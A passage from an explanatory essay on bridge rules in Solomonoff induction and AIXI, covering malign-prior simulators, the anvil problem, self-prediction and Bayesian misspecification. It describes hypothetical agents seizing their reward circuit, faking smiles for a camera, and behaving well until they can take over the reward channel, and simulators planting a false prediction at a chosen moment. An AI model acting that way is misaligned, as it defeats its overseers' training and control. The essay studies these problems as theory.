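Dai's other reasons are stronger. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own program lengths, and he saw no reason to prefer one. All of them also give zero weight to structures that no program can compute, although such structures might exist. He feared that someone would build UDASSA into an AI, which would then deny that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever it observed. He came to see the weights as a measure of how much a person cares about each outcome, which can vary between people. This view is not much help in predicting camera data, because prediction still requires probabilities.

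### Does the bridge add length if it follows from the physics?

In November 2025 a LessWrong post, *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, applied this kind of accounting to consciousness, reconstructing an argument from a talk by a writer called cube_flipper. "SI" is Solomonoff induction. Computationalists hold that what a brain experiences depends only on the computations it carries out, so a perfect digital simulation would have the same experiences. The rival view, which the post calls physicalist, identifies experience with a fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field.

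In this argument, a model of the world has three parts: a physics, a general rule that says what it is like to be any given region of space-time, and a pointer to one region. Physicalists and computationalists both need the physics and the pointer, so the comparison between them depends on the general rule. A physicalist rule has to pick out a pattern in a field. A computationalist rule has to do something similar and then interpret voltages as logic gates, gates as machine code, and machine code as programs, possibly through many more layers. If both rules fit the data equally well, Solomonoff induction gives more weight to the shorter one, and the argument's conclusion is that we should too.

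The post's author doesn't accept the conclusion but finds the premises hard to dismiss. The obvious way to avoid the conclusion is to find a short, general definition of what it means for a physical system to implement a computation. The author suspects that one exists, but nobody has produced it, and it might be uncomputable, which would make it infinitely long by Solomonoff's standards. One commenter pointed out that the physicalist rule could become the longer one if a mind kept moving between different kinds of hardware, since the rule would need a new clause for each. The author was sympathetic, but replied that a physicalist would expect the experience to change with the hardware.

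Another commenter rejected the accounting, arguing that if experience follows necessarily from the physical laws, the program doesn't need to specify the bridge, so the bridge should add no length.

This objection treats modeling the rules that determine the data and selecting which data to output as one task. The digits of π follow from arithmetic, but a program that can do arithmetic won't print them without extra code for π. Similarly, the contents of a camera's memory may follow from the physics, but the predictor still needs code to print those bits rather than the temperature of the Sun. Even if the commenter is right that there is no further fact about experience to specify, the pointer and read-out code would be just as long, and only that code matters for a machine that predicts its own inputs.

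### Simulators who choose the data

A bridge rule that takes many bits to specify gives an advantage to any hypothesis that can do without one. In 2016 Christiano argued that this could make Solomonoff's predictor dangerous to rely on, because intelligent beings inside some of its hypotheses could deliberately exploit the advantage. People now call this the argument that the universal prior is "malign".

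Some short programs simulate worlds with simple laws, and since Solomonoff induction does not penalize running time, a few of these worlds run long enough to produce civilizations. Their inhabitants can work out that certain places in their world are very easy to specify, such as the cell at the origin of the grid on every thousandth step, so a short program can output whatever they write there. They can also work out that predictors elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions. If they want to influence such a decision, they simulate the predictor's surroundings, write its true data in the easy place until the predictor relies on their output, and then write false data at a moment they choose.

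Whether this works depends on lengths. Let W and R be the true physics and the true bridge rule, W′ and R′ the simulators' physics and the easy read-out rule, and k the cost of their choosing this agent's data out of everything they might have written. If they devote a 2^(−k) share of their effort to this agent, the cost is k bits. The simulation hypothesis then starts ahead if

ℓ(W′) + ℓ(R′) + k < ℓ(W) + ℓ(R)

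The true hypothesis must specify the location of an ordinary camera among 10^80 places, which takes 266 bits. The simulators can ignore almost all of those places and focus on predictors that control something valuable. If a universe contains a million of these, choosing one takes only 20 bits. But the simulators also have to guess which physics to simulate, and if they guess by simplicity, k includes something close to ℓ(W). Describing their own world and its read-out rule must then take no more bits than they save on the address and the bridge.

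The simulation hypothesis that Kosoy described to Filan avoids that extra length if the simulators live under the same physics as everyone else. W and W′ are then the same, so the comparison is between ℓ(R′) + k and ℓ(R). The hypothesis can cause trouble even if the simulators aren't hostile, because an AI that believes in them has a reason to act for their benefit and not for ours.

The simulators might not know what to do, because they would have to guess which programming language the predictor uses, which places are easy to specify in that language, and which agents are worth the effort. Each guess divides their influence among more options, which adds to k. This is a serious difficulty, but it adds only the logarithm of the number of options, so even a billion equally good candidates would add only about 30 bits.

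Solomonoff's theorem limits the damage. Suppose the simulation hypotheses together start with 2^100 times the weight of the true one. Whatever they predict, the predictor's total loss is at most about 100 bits more than it would be with the true hypothesis alone. That extra loss could come from a single bit that the predictor gets wrong with near certainty, or from a hundred bits that it predicts no better than a coin toss. After that, the true hypothesis outweighs the simulation hypotheses. This is reassuring for a weather forecaster, but less so for an agent that makes one irreversible decision, because the simulators can choose when the error happens. And if a false warning leads the agent to avoid an action, the agent never gets the data that could refute the warning.

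A more radical reply is that the predictor isn't making a mistake. If one ought to believe what the prior implies, and it implies that one is probably in a simulation, then one should believe that. But few people trust the universal prior that much. The relevant gap may be a hundred bits, and changing the programming language can create or remove a gap of that size. The 2025 post is milder. It treats malign priors as a reason to worry about Solomonoff induction but keeps the preference for simpler theories.

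Designers could also change the prior. If they penalized a hypothesis one bit for every doubling of its running time, a simulation that took 2^100 times as long as the direct calculation would lose a hundred-bit advantage. But a real predictor doesn't have the computing power for the direct calculation either. It has to use shortcuts, and simulators could use them too. Alternatively, designers could reduce the simulators' advantage directly by making the true bridge rule add little length to a hypothesis. If it added none, as the commenter on the 2025 post believed, most of the simulators' saving would vanish, but something would still have to supply the code that picks out one camera's data. Kosoy's own theory tries to do without a separate bridge rule.

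## What goes wrong when the bridge rule is fixed: AIXI

AIXI can learn most of a bridge rule, because each program it considers includes the code that turns a simulated world into camera data. Hutter's definition fixes only the last step, in which AIXI perceives whatever bit the program writes. Critics think this bridge axiom prevents AIXI from ever understanding that it has a body.

Bensinger gives an example of two machines that exchange bits. Alice is the agent, and Everett stands for everything else that affects Alice's success. Each is a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, and each has an input tape, a work tape and an output tape. Whatever either machine writes on its output tape appears on the other's input tape, and nothing else passes between them.

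Each of Alice's hypotheses is a program for Everett. Such a program can simulate a galaxy, but it can't write on Alice's work tape, where Alice keeps its memories and probabilities. Alice therefore can't model a pill that erases its memories, though people can easily imagine one. In Alice's model, a pill can change only the bits that arrive afterwards, and Alice will go on remembering everything and choosing well. No hypothesis can describe a new sensor whose readings aren't on the fixed list of inputs, just as Cai's three colours couldn't describe smells. In Bensinger's version, the turns also never run out, so Alice's perception can't end.

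### Channels that nobody listed

Real machines affect their surroundings in ways other than through their official outputs. Soares illustrates this with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes, each worth a reward of 1. It can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten. To crack the box, it has to reverse a hash, a scrambling function that is very hard to undo, and this takes an enormous amount of computation. But the box contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys all the prizes.

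The two-machine model can't represent this problem. It treats an agent as a function from past observations to actions, and leaves out the work needed to compute that function. Suppose two machines both crack the box, one on a cool, efficient chip and the other on a chip that runs hot. The first gets 10 and the second gets 0, but they are identical as functions, so the model gives them the same score. Everett's program could include a particular machine's heat, since a deterministic machine does the same work whenever it has the same history. But Everett would then have to contain a copy of that machine, and any other agent that played the game would be scored on that machine's temperature instead of its own.

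AIXI evaluates a plan by running each environment program on the planned actions, which is always possible because the program accepts any actions as input. Soares also points out that when the agent is a deterministic part of the world, it isn't clear what it means to ask what would happen if it took an action it doesn't in fact take.

A system can also have inputs that a model of it doesn't list. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on an evolutionary search for a circuit that would oscillate, or produce a regularly repeating signal. As Soares describes it, the search found a design that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A model that gave the circuit a fixed set of inputs could not have represented the signal that explained its behaviour.

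Despite these examples, the two-machine model is fairly accurate for some systems, such as a well-shielded computer with a single cable. But all of AIXI's hypotheses assume the model holds, so AIXI can't learn where the model fails.

### The anvil and two related problems

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI's design produces three symptoms. The first is that AIXI has no concept of its own death. If someone could run AIXI in a robot and rewarded it for exploring, it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, which Yudkowsky calls the anvil problem. AIXI may know exactly what the anvil will do to the robot's computer. But its hypotheses are about which bits come next, and in Bensinger's account they always predict that more bits will come. If AIXI has noticed grit on the camera lens, it might expect to see better once the anvil has destroyed the camera.

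Bensinger argues that even if AIXI allowed programs that halt, which is an obvious fix, it would favor programs that don't, because they are shorter. For example, one program might reproduce all of AIXI's past data and halt when an anvil fills the camera's view. Removing the halting clause gives a shorter program that reproduces the same data and then continues. If the clause takes 20 bits, the shorter program starts with about a million times the weight. AIXI's experience can't change this ratio, because both programs have predicted everything correctly so far and AIXI has never seen its own data stop.

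This works against a program with an explicit clause about halting, but a program can also stop printing without one. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, noted in a later comment on Bensinger's dialogue that some programs loop forever without printing anything more, so AIXI does consider histories that end. For example, a program might simulate the robot's world and print the contents of one memory register. When the anvil crushes the register, the read-out code might search for it forever and print nothing. To keep printing, the program would need extra code for what to print instead, so the program that stops printing would be shorter.

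Another commenter similarly suspected that a program which models the whole physical world needs a special exception to keep producing data after the computer is gone. A third replied that every hypothesis already treats that computer as special, because its data are what the program has to print. Which program is shorter depends on the read-out code and the programming language, and nobody has worked this out for a realistic case. So the halting argument shows only that AIXI could be badly wrong about anvils.

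Bensinger calls the second symptom preference solipsism. As AIXI learns about its hardware, it will find the circuit that carries its reward, and controlling that circuit will produce reward more reliably than doing what the designers wanted. Soares imagines an agent that gets rewards when its video input shows smiling human faces. It can put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. If people punish such tricks, the agent has a reason to behave well until it can take over the reward channel permanently. In 2011, Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent based on AIXI, each with access to a "delusion box" that could rewrite its inputs. They argued that every agent except the one whose goal was knowledge would use the box constantly.

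AIXI is working as defined when it seizes its reward circuit, since Hutter defined it to maximize reward. The bridge axiom isn't the main cause of this behavior. Alex Mennen has proposed a variant of AIXI with goals about what happens inside the environment program. That agent would have less reason to seize its reward circuit, but it would keep the same kind of hypotheses as AIXI and might still drop the anvil.

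The third symptom is that AIXI can't understand self-improvement. Its formula values each plan by assuming that AIXI will use everything it has observed to choose the best available action at every later turn. Under that assumption, a faster processor or a larger memory can't improve its choices. AIXI could learn that people reward it for installing new chips, but this wouldn't teach it what makes a machine think better. One reader of Bensinger's posts saw an advantage in this limitation, because a hostile machine that had it might wreck itself while trying to take over the nearest computer.

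For AIXI, the assumption is correct as long as its hardware keeps running, because a machine with unlimited computing power has nothing to gain from an upgrade. The assumption is wrong for anything people could build. AIXItl, a computable version, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but it exceeds both limits itself, so it is never among its own hypotheses. When it considers programs of up to 1,000 bits, it needs more than 10^300 steps per turn. If two identical copies met, neither could fully model the other.

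### Can training or extra hypotheses fix it?

Bensinger wrote his post as a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia. Xia first proposes training AIXI with near misses. The trainers could lower its reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil, or they could stick a magnet to a fuse and let it notice that its right arm has slowed down. Xia argues that a predictor as good as AIXI should be able to generalize from eight dangers to a ninth without understanding what death is.

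Bensinger objects that this teaches AIXI what its trainers will punish, not what will destroy it. If the trainers wouldn't recognise an exotic danger, AIXI has no reason to avoid it. AIXI may also learn that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and go to the edge of the cliff when nobody is around. If it suspected a large reward at the bottom, small punishments wouldn't stop it from jumping. The trainers would have to make it expect a loss about as large as all the reward it could otherwise get. They also can't teach it much about damage to its memory if the damage makes it forget the lesson.

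Three AIXI specialists commented on Bensinger's posts, and he published their comments anonymously. One of them called the dialogue good philosophy. Another rejected most of the criticism, pointing out that no learner knows anvils are dangerous before it has learned something about the world, and that trainers would protect AIXI much as parents protect children. This might even be easier than parenting, since AIXI explores no more than is rational. The specialist added that AIXI doesn't need a special concept of death. It can consider the hypothesis that it will see black forever and receive the lowest possible reward, and an agent that expects this will behave much like one that expects to die.

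In the dialogue, Bensinger replies that every run of zeros in AIXI's experience has eventually been followed by a one, so AIXI would expect the same this time. But a commenter imagined an AIXI agent whose experience would be different because it runs on several machines in different places, all sharing their data. When something destroys one machine, its part of the input goes permanently blank, and the agent can no longer act there. After a few such losses, the natural extrapolation is that losing every machine would blank out all of the input. Training by partial damage could probably produce sensible behaviour in this case, where the agent loses only senses and limbs.

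Damage to the agent's thinking is harder to deal with, but the specialist argued that AIXI can represent it too. If someone alters the chip so that choosing action 1 has the effect of action 2, this is another computable environment, in which AIXI's outputs do different things. The same method covers the hypothesis that after a certain pill, AIXI's choices have no effect and some other program controls the robot. Alice's model can therefore express more than it first seems, because Everett can ignore or alter whatever Alice sends. Bensinger conceded in the comments that AIXI's hypotheses include experts on its situation who could advise it well, but wrote that they seem unlikely to get a reasonable prior probability.

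His worry about the prior seems justified. People who know that their brains do their thinking can watch what a drug does to others and expect it to do the same to them. AIXI doesn't treat other minds as examples of its own kind, so it needs a separate clause stating that its outputs will stop mattering after the pill, and its past data may contain no evidence for that clause.

Xia also suggests adding a third symbol, 2, to stand for death, and deleting every hypothesis in which a 2 is followed by anything but more 2s. This makes death easy to define, but an agent that has only seen zeros and ones has little reason to expect a 2 after the anvil. Bensinger compares this to expecting the word "pineapple" in a list of numbers. Another idea is to delete the hypotheses in which good rewards continue after a fatal accident. That would be very useful, but the designers would have to list everything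 a camera might show just before such an accident. Xia also proposes starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it fears returning there when its body breaks. Bensinger doubts that such a large false belief would leave the rest of AIXI's beliefs intact.

Xia argues that AIXI already contains the solution. Any embedded reasoner that people could build would be a computer program, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses, and if it predicts better, AIXI will come to rely on it. But AIXI gives programs more weight only for predicting its inputs. Bensinger replies that for every program that reasons sensibly about anvils, a simpler one matches its record so far and predicts wrongly afterwards. As with halting, he hasn't proved that the simpler program always exists. If it does, AIXI will favor it, because the two programs disagree only about what follows the damage, when it is too late to compare them.

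According to Wyeth, Hutter thinks the anvil problem won't matter in practice. An agent can watch its own hand through its camera as it writes, and from such observations it will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. But damage to that part is what the agent most needs to foresee. Bensinger, however, has no finished alternative. Xia calls "let's be more naturalistic" a bumper sticker, and points out that nobody has shown that a prior over simple universes and simple bridge hypotheses would do better. Bensinger accepts that this is a reasonable worry.

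### Reading missing probability as death

The programs that fall silent leave a trace in AIXI's mathematics. Because of them, its probabilities for the next percept, meaning the next observation and reward together, can add up to less than 1. If h is the history so far, including the action just taken, the shortfall is

L(h) = 1 − Σ P(e | h), summed over every possible percept e

If AIXI gives one percept a probability of 0.5, another 0.3 and the rest zero, the total falls 0.2 short of 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, since an agent that gets no further percepts can take no further actions.

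Martin and colleagues prove that for an agent that maximizes expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where every reward is 0. Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on the range of rewards. Consider an agent that knows its environment and can either stay alive, for an average reward of 0.4 per turn, or jump off a cliff. It stays alive, because 0.4 is better than 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive brings −0.6 per turn while death is still worth 0, so the agent jumps. Subtracting a constant from all rewards usually doesn't change what an agent does, but it does here because the subtraction doesn't apply to the turns after death. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a tripwire, by building an agent that destroys itself once it is capable enough, though they admit that a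 suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

AIXI doesn't know its environment in advance, and surviving leads it to underestimate its risk of death. Suppose that each turn carries a 10% risk of death, and AIXI compares this true hypothesis with one that is identical except that it carries no risk. If AIXI is still alive after 50 turns, the data it has seen are 1/0.9^50, or about 194, times as probable on the safe hypothesis as on the true one. AIXI can never observe its own death, which is the event that would count against the safe hypothesis. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the path it actually takes, however dangerous that path is. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

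AIXI can therefore represent its own death, if one accepts this interpretation. But the probabilities also have to sum to less than one at the right moments, such as just after the anvil lands, and programs can stop producing output for reasons unrelated to the anvil. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match the chance of death. They think it is as natural to interpret the shortfall as ignorance, meaning that the program has stopped making predictions and anything might happen next. They then study an agent that assumes the worst continuation its range of rewards allows, although they say that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

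The two readings agree if the lowest possible reward is 0, but otherwise they can recommend different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always brings a reward of 1. A risky action brings 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its size, the second for a quarter, and so on. The total values are:

| Policy | Shortfall read as death | Shortfall read as ignorance |
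|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that interprets the shortfall as death should play safe, while one that interprets it as ignorance should take the risk, because the worst outcome it can imagine after a shortfall is a reward of 1 on every turn. The bridge axiom is the same in both cases. A percept is still whatever symbol the environment program writes, and the agent infers death or ignorance when the program writes nothing.

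### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI predicts its percepts but chooses its actions without predicting them. An obvious way to make it more like an embedded agent is to have it predict both. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse such an agent, joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff induction to a single sequence of actions and percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail.

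The paper proves that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on predicting that the next percept will be a copy, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this failure because its hypotheses take the actions as given, and one of them is a short program that copies them.

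The failure may never happen in practice, though. The troublesome sequences are uncomputable, and an adversary chooses them in the proof. Wyeth and Hutter allow this because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it has no guarantee of learning to predict them. But joint AIXI's own choices might never form such a sequence. The paper also shows that if one rescales the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually predicts any deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever the actions are. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments that involve chance. The rescaling also removes the shortfall that Martin and colleagues interpret as death, so the rescaled agent is certain that its data will never end.

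In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to include the agent in its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a "universe" that contains both the agent and its surroundings, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. If the agent gives the true universe positive weight, its predictions converge on the true probabilities, even if the environment contains other agents that keep learning and changing.

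It is hard to make sure that the true universe has any weight. Suppose two agents each have a list of strategies that the other might follow. One agent's best strategy may be missing from the other's list. Adding it changes the other agent's beliefs, which may change its best strategy to one that is missing from the first agent's list, and so on. The lists have to contain the best strategies of agents that use those same lists. Earlier researchers achieved this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can use the device. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an alternative exists, a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

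Their theory also changes how agents treat each other. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours simplicity leads an agent to treat its own choices as evidence about what others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it has a reason to cooperate.

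This work fixes the problem with self-prediction and answers Bensinger's complaint that none of AIXI's hypotheses contains AIXI. An agent that predicts its own actions can also represent the hypothesis that it will choose badly after taking a certain pill, a hypothesis that AIXI's formula rules out. But the predictor is still idealized, with unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter regard that as the serious limitation of the earlier version of AIXI with reflective oracles, because it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

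The bridge axiom also remains. A universe in Meulemans and colleagues' theory assigns probabilities to sequences of actions and percepts drawn from fixed lists, without having to specify which chip or camera they belong to. If the agent's actions became erratic the last time an engineer opened its case, it could learn to expect this again. But to predict the effect of a new kind of damage from the physics of its chip, it would need a hypothesis about which voltages are its memory. Orseau and Ring's 2012 model embeds the agent further in its environment, and in the model's most extreme form the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

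## What goes wrong when the lowest level of physics is fixed

AIXI's hypotheses can contain any computable physics, but its definition fixes how they produce observations. A designer could do the reverse by building in what the world is made of and letting the bridge rule vary. Today the designer might choose qubits, two-level quantum systems that are the quantum version of a bit. In a 2014 comment, Bensinger pointed out that someone designing such a machine around 1900 might have thought it safe to build in atoms.

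How much harm this does depends on what the world is really like. Another commenter in the same thread imagined a machine that thinks it stores its memories by flipping qubits, when in fact it is wiggling a higher-dimensional membrane that behaves like qubits under most circumstances. If qubits can simulate the membrane exactly, the machine can still reach the truth indirectly, through a hypothesis that describes an enormous qubit computer simulating membranes and a bridge that connects observations to things inside the simulation. Suppose this hypothesis is 500 bits longer than the best theory that stops at qubits. It starts with 2^500 times less weight, but if its loss is a thousandth of a bit lower per observation, it catches up after 500,000 observations. The machine would still wrongly believe that qubits are the lowest level of physics, and might waste effort looking for the computer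 that runs the simulation.

The problem is worse if qubits can only approximate the deeper level. Suppose that level is continuous, and small differences in it grow tenfold every second. A model that records the starting state to 20 decimal places can no longer predict the state after about 20 seconds. The machine can add qubits to predict a few seconds further, but this makes its hypothesis longer. Every hypothesis it can form is still false and eventually mispredicts something.

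A built-in bridge can also attach observations to things that don't exist. A designer in 1900 might have made it an axiom that the needle of a charge meter moves only when atoms carry charge to or from its metal plate. When ultraviolet light moved the needle by knocking electrons out of the metal, the machine would have to conclude that atoms were leaving the plate, however often searches for them failed. Adding hypotheses about electrons wouldn't help, because under the axiom, only atoms can move the needle.

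### Zero probability and the least bad hypothesis

Bayes's rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A hypothesis that starts at one in a million reaches even odds after six observations that are each ten times as probable under it as under its rivals. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, since zero times anything is zero. The commenter with the membrane made the same point with a machine that is 99% sure the sky is orange, an error that one look would correct. Statisticians have a maxim against such zeros called Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and truths. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) credits the maxim to Dennis Lindley.

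If the truth has probability zero, something else has to get the probability. Suppose a coin is fair, but a machine can consider only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time, and starts with equal confidence in both. It sees 50 heads in 100 flips. The odds for 60% are then

(0.6^50 × 0.4^50) ÷ (0.3^50 × 0.7^50) = (0.24 ÷ 0.21)^50 ≈ 794

or about 800 to 1. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads they are about 10^29 to 1. The machine is practically certain of a falsehood, and more data only make it more certain. The same 1,000 flips are about 700 million times as probable on a fair coin as on a 60% coin, but the machine has no hypothesis that could benefit from this.

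Robert Berk published the general result in 1966. A hypothesis's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is the average extra loss per observation from predicting with it instead of with the true probabilities. For the fair coin, it is about 0.03 bits for the 60% hypothesis and 0.13 bits for the 30% one. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that with a finite list of hypotheses, the probability ends up on the one with the smallest divergence, provided that each starts with a probability above zero and there is no tie. The textbook case assumes that observations are independent, like coin flips, but a robot's camera images depend on each other. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) gives conditions under which the probabilities still converge for dependent observations.

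When two hypotheses tie, the machine can become nearly certain of each in turn. Suppose the coin is fair and the machine can consider only 40% and 60% chances of heads. The odds then depend on how far heads are ahead of tails. After 10,000 flips, a lead of 100 in either direction is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 for the hypothesis it favours. But the lead will keep changing sides forever, and the favoured hypothesis will change with it.

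Bayes's rule doesn't show that the true hypothesis is missing, because it only compares the available hypotheses with each other. A separate check could show this. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, 500 heads in 1,000 flips would be more than six standard deviations below the expected 600. A machine that ran this check would learn that its list was missing a hypothesis, but it wouldn't learn which one.

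### Learning with a model that is known to be wrong

Statisticians call a model misspecified when the process that produces the data isn't among its hypotheses, and they regard this as the normal case. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that the influence of a badly chosen prior fades with more data, while the influence of a wrong model generally doesn't.

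One remedy he describes slows the machine's learning by raising the probability of the data to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the 100 coin flips give odds of 28 to 1 instead of 800 to 1. This reduces overconfidence for a while, but the machine still converges on the 60% hypothesis, and after 1,000 flips the odds exceed 10^14 to 1.

Other methods limit how much a single surprising observation can count. Under the usual rule, one event to which a hypothesis gave almost no probability can outweigh thousands that it predicted well, so a few faulty readings can badly distort the result. But Jewson also remarks that outliers, which people usually blame on the data, may equally mean that the model lacks something. For a machine with the wrong physics built in, surprising observations are the most valuable evidence it has, and a method that gives them less weight could make things worse.

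McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a method that scores the hypotheses' combined prediction, weighted by how much the learner believes each one. Ordinary Bayesian learning scores each hypothesis separately, so with enough data nearly all the weight goes to the best one. For the coin, the new method would settle near a weight of 2/3 on the 60% hypothesis and 1/3 on the 30% hypothesis, because that combination predicts heads exactly half the time. If one hypothesis were true, it would still get all the weight with enough data. Weight that stays spread across several hypotheses is a sign that the model is wrong. McLatchie and colleagues think this is closer to how scientists react. The standard model of cosmology predicts a rate of expansion for the universe that conflicts with direct measurements, and more measurements of the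 same kind don't make anyone more confident in the best-fitting version of the model.

The method has no simple rule for revising the weights when one more observation arrives, which makes it awkward for an agent that learns continually. It also can't represent anything outside the range of its hypotheses. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, no blend of 30% and 60% would predict better than 60% alone, so the 60% hypothesis would get all the weight and the warning would disappear.

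### How a flexible bridge hides the error

If the machine with the two coin hypotheses is also uncertain about its sensor, it can combine either hypothesis with a sensor fault. Two of the combinations make exactly the same predictions as a fair coin with a good sensor.

| Coin | Sensor | Heads recorded | Heads expected from a perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% heads (the truth) | accurate | 50% | 50% |
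| 60% heads | records one head in six as tails | 50% | 60% |
| 30% heads | records two tails in seven as heads | 50% | 30% |

If the clause about one head in six takes ten bits, its better predictions make up for the added length after about 340 flips. The machine then predicts as well as if it knew the truth. The check that would have caught the missing hypothesis finds nothing wrong, since 500 recorded heads in 1,000 flips is what the machine expects. McLatchie and colleagues' method would no longer help either, because a single combination now predicts as well as possible.

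A machine committed to qubits could likewise attribute any observation that qubits don't explain to noise in a detector. If someone replaced the coin sensor with a better one, the machine would expect 60% heads and see 50%, but it could still conclude that the new sensor had the old fault. This explanation becomes less believable with each replacement if the machine assumes that faults arise independently, but a designer who wanted a very flexible bridge might not have built in that assumption.

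Making the bridge rules rigid in response would be a mistake, because sometimes the sensor is at fault. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's main example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that her test strips are perfect, that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and that a careless one infects 20%. All five tests come back positive. On her assumptions, these results multiply the odds that the kitchen is careless rather than careful by about three million. But even in a careless kitchen, the probability that all five dishes are infected is only about 1 in 3,000, so the inspector begins to suspect that the strips were contaminated. If she had given contamination a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, it would now be at least three times as probable as a careless kitchen.

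The inspector and the coin machine both change the bridge, but only the inspector is right to do so. In both cases the new bridge fits the data far better than the old one, so a good fit can't show that the change was correct. The coin machine goes wrong because the true explanation wasn't available to it and the bridge was the only thing it could adjust.

### Can anyone formalize open-mindedness?

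Bensinger's remark about atoms came from an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo in the comments to *Bridge Collapse*. The post had said that, since we live in a world made of physics, we want a physicalist machine that doesn't think everything is made of abstract objects or monads, Leibniz's simple, mind-like substances. Kokotajlo objected that we don't yet know that the world is made of physics. Building in wave-particles would be a mistake if the world turned out to consist of strings, and for the same reason he didn't want to exclude ontologies that look nothing like physics. For example, we might be in a simulation run in a universe with completely different laws.

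Bensinger answered that he hadn't meant to give such ideas zero probability. He wanted the machine's beliefs to approach the truth quickly, and he expected the truth to look reasonably similar to current physics. Kokotajlo replied that suitable priors would achieve this without excluding anything. He thought designers wouldn't have to formalize many different ontologies, only "a general open-mindedness towards considering different ontologies".

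Bensinger suspected that nobody could formalize this, or at least not in a form people could check, because someone would have to decide what counts as an ontology. He saw no principled way to accept "the world is made of partless fundamental ideas" and reject "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a linguist's example of grammatical nonsense. Kokotajlo thought the distinction was easy to make, because any hypothesis about the lowest level of the world is explicitly about that level, and one only has to tell hypotheses from non-hypotheses. He added that people can consider strange ontologies, and that we shouldn't make a machine more limited than ourselves.

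In a parallel discussion, Bensinger told the membrane commenter that he accepted limits mainly because it's harder to build a self-correcting reasoner than to be one. People have to check the machine's prior before they switch it on, and this gets harder as the hypotheses get stranger. Program length assigns probabilities simply and uniformly, but only to computable hypotheses. If designers improvised a rule for the rest, they might give too much probability to a hypothesis like "the irreducible witch down the street did it". The commenter replied that evidence will correct a prior that is slightly too high, but not one that is zero. That is usually right, but evidence can't correct the prior in time if a false hypothesis predicts the same data as the truth until it is too late, like the one about simulators who tamper with a single important prediction.

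Kokotajlo's appeal to human abilities doesn't settle much, because people can consider strange ontologies without being able to write down how they do it. But he may have been right that the line is easy to draw. Wenmackers and Romeijn define an empirical hypothesis by the probabilities it assigns to possible evidence, regardless of the underlying theory. By that standard, "the world is made of partless ideas" becomes an empirical hypothesis once someone adds a bridge rule that assigns probabilities to what a camera will record. The same is true of the sentence about green ideas. Until someone supplies such a rule, a machine can ignore both sentences without losing any predictions.

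Wenmackers and Romeijn also formalize part of the open-mindedness that Kokotajlo wanted. Their learner has explicit hypotheses and a catch-all, which covers all the ways of assigning probabilities to the evidence that don't match any known theory. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the learner takes it out of the catch-all, gives it a probability and keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses the same. If somebody mentioned fair coins to the coin machine after 100 flips, it would add a fair-coin hypothesis and keep the odds between the other two at 800 to 1.

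*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) proves that this can prevent the learner from ever settling on the truth. Someone can always invent a hypothesis that fits all the past data perfectly but is wrong about the future. If people keep proposing such hypotheses, the learner can keep adopting them, even though it has already considered the true one. The paper's repaired version avoids this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for data that arrived before anyone proposed it. The first hundred flips are about eight times as probable on a fair coin as on a 60% coin, but this would not count in the fair coin's favour. Nor would the inspector's five positive tests count in favour of contaminated strips, which seems a serious drawback.

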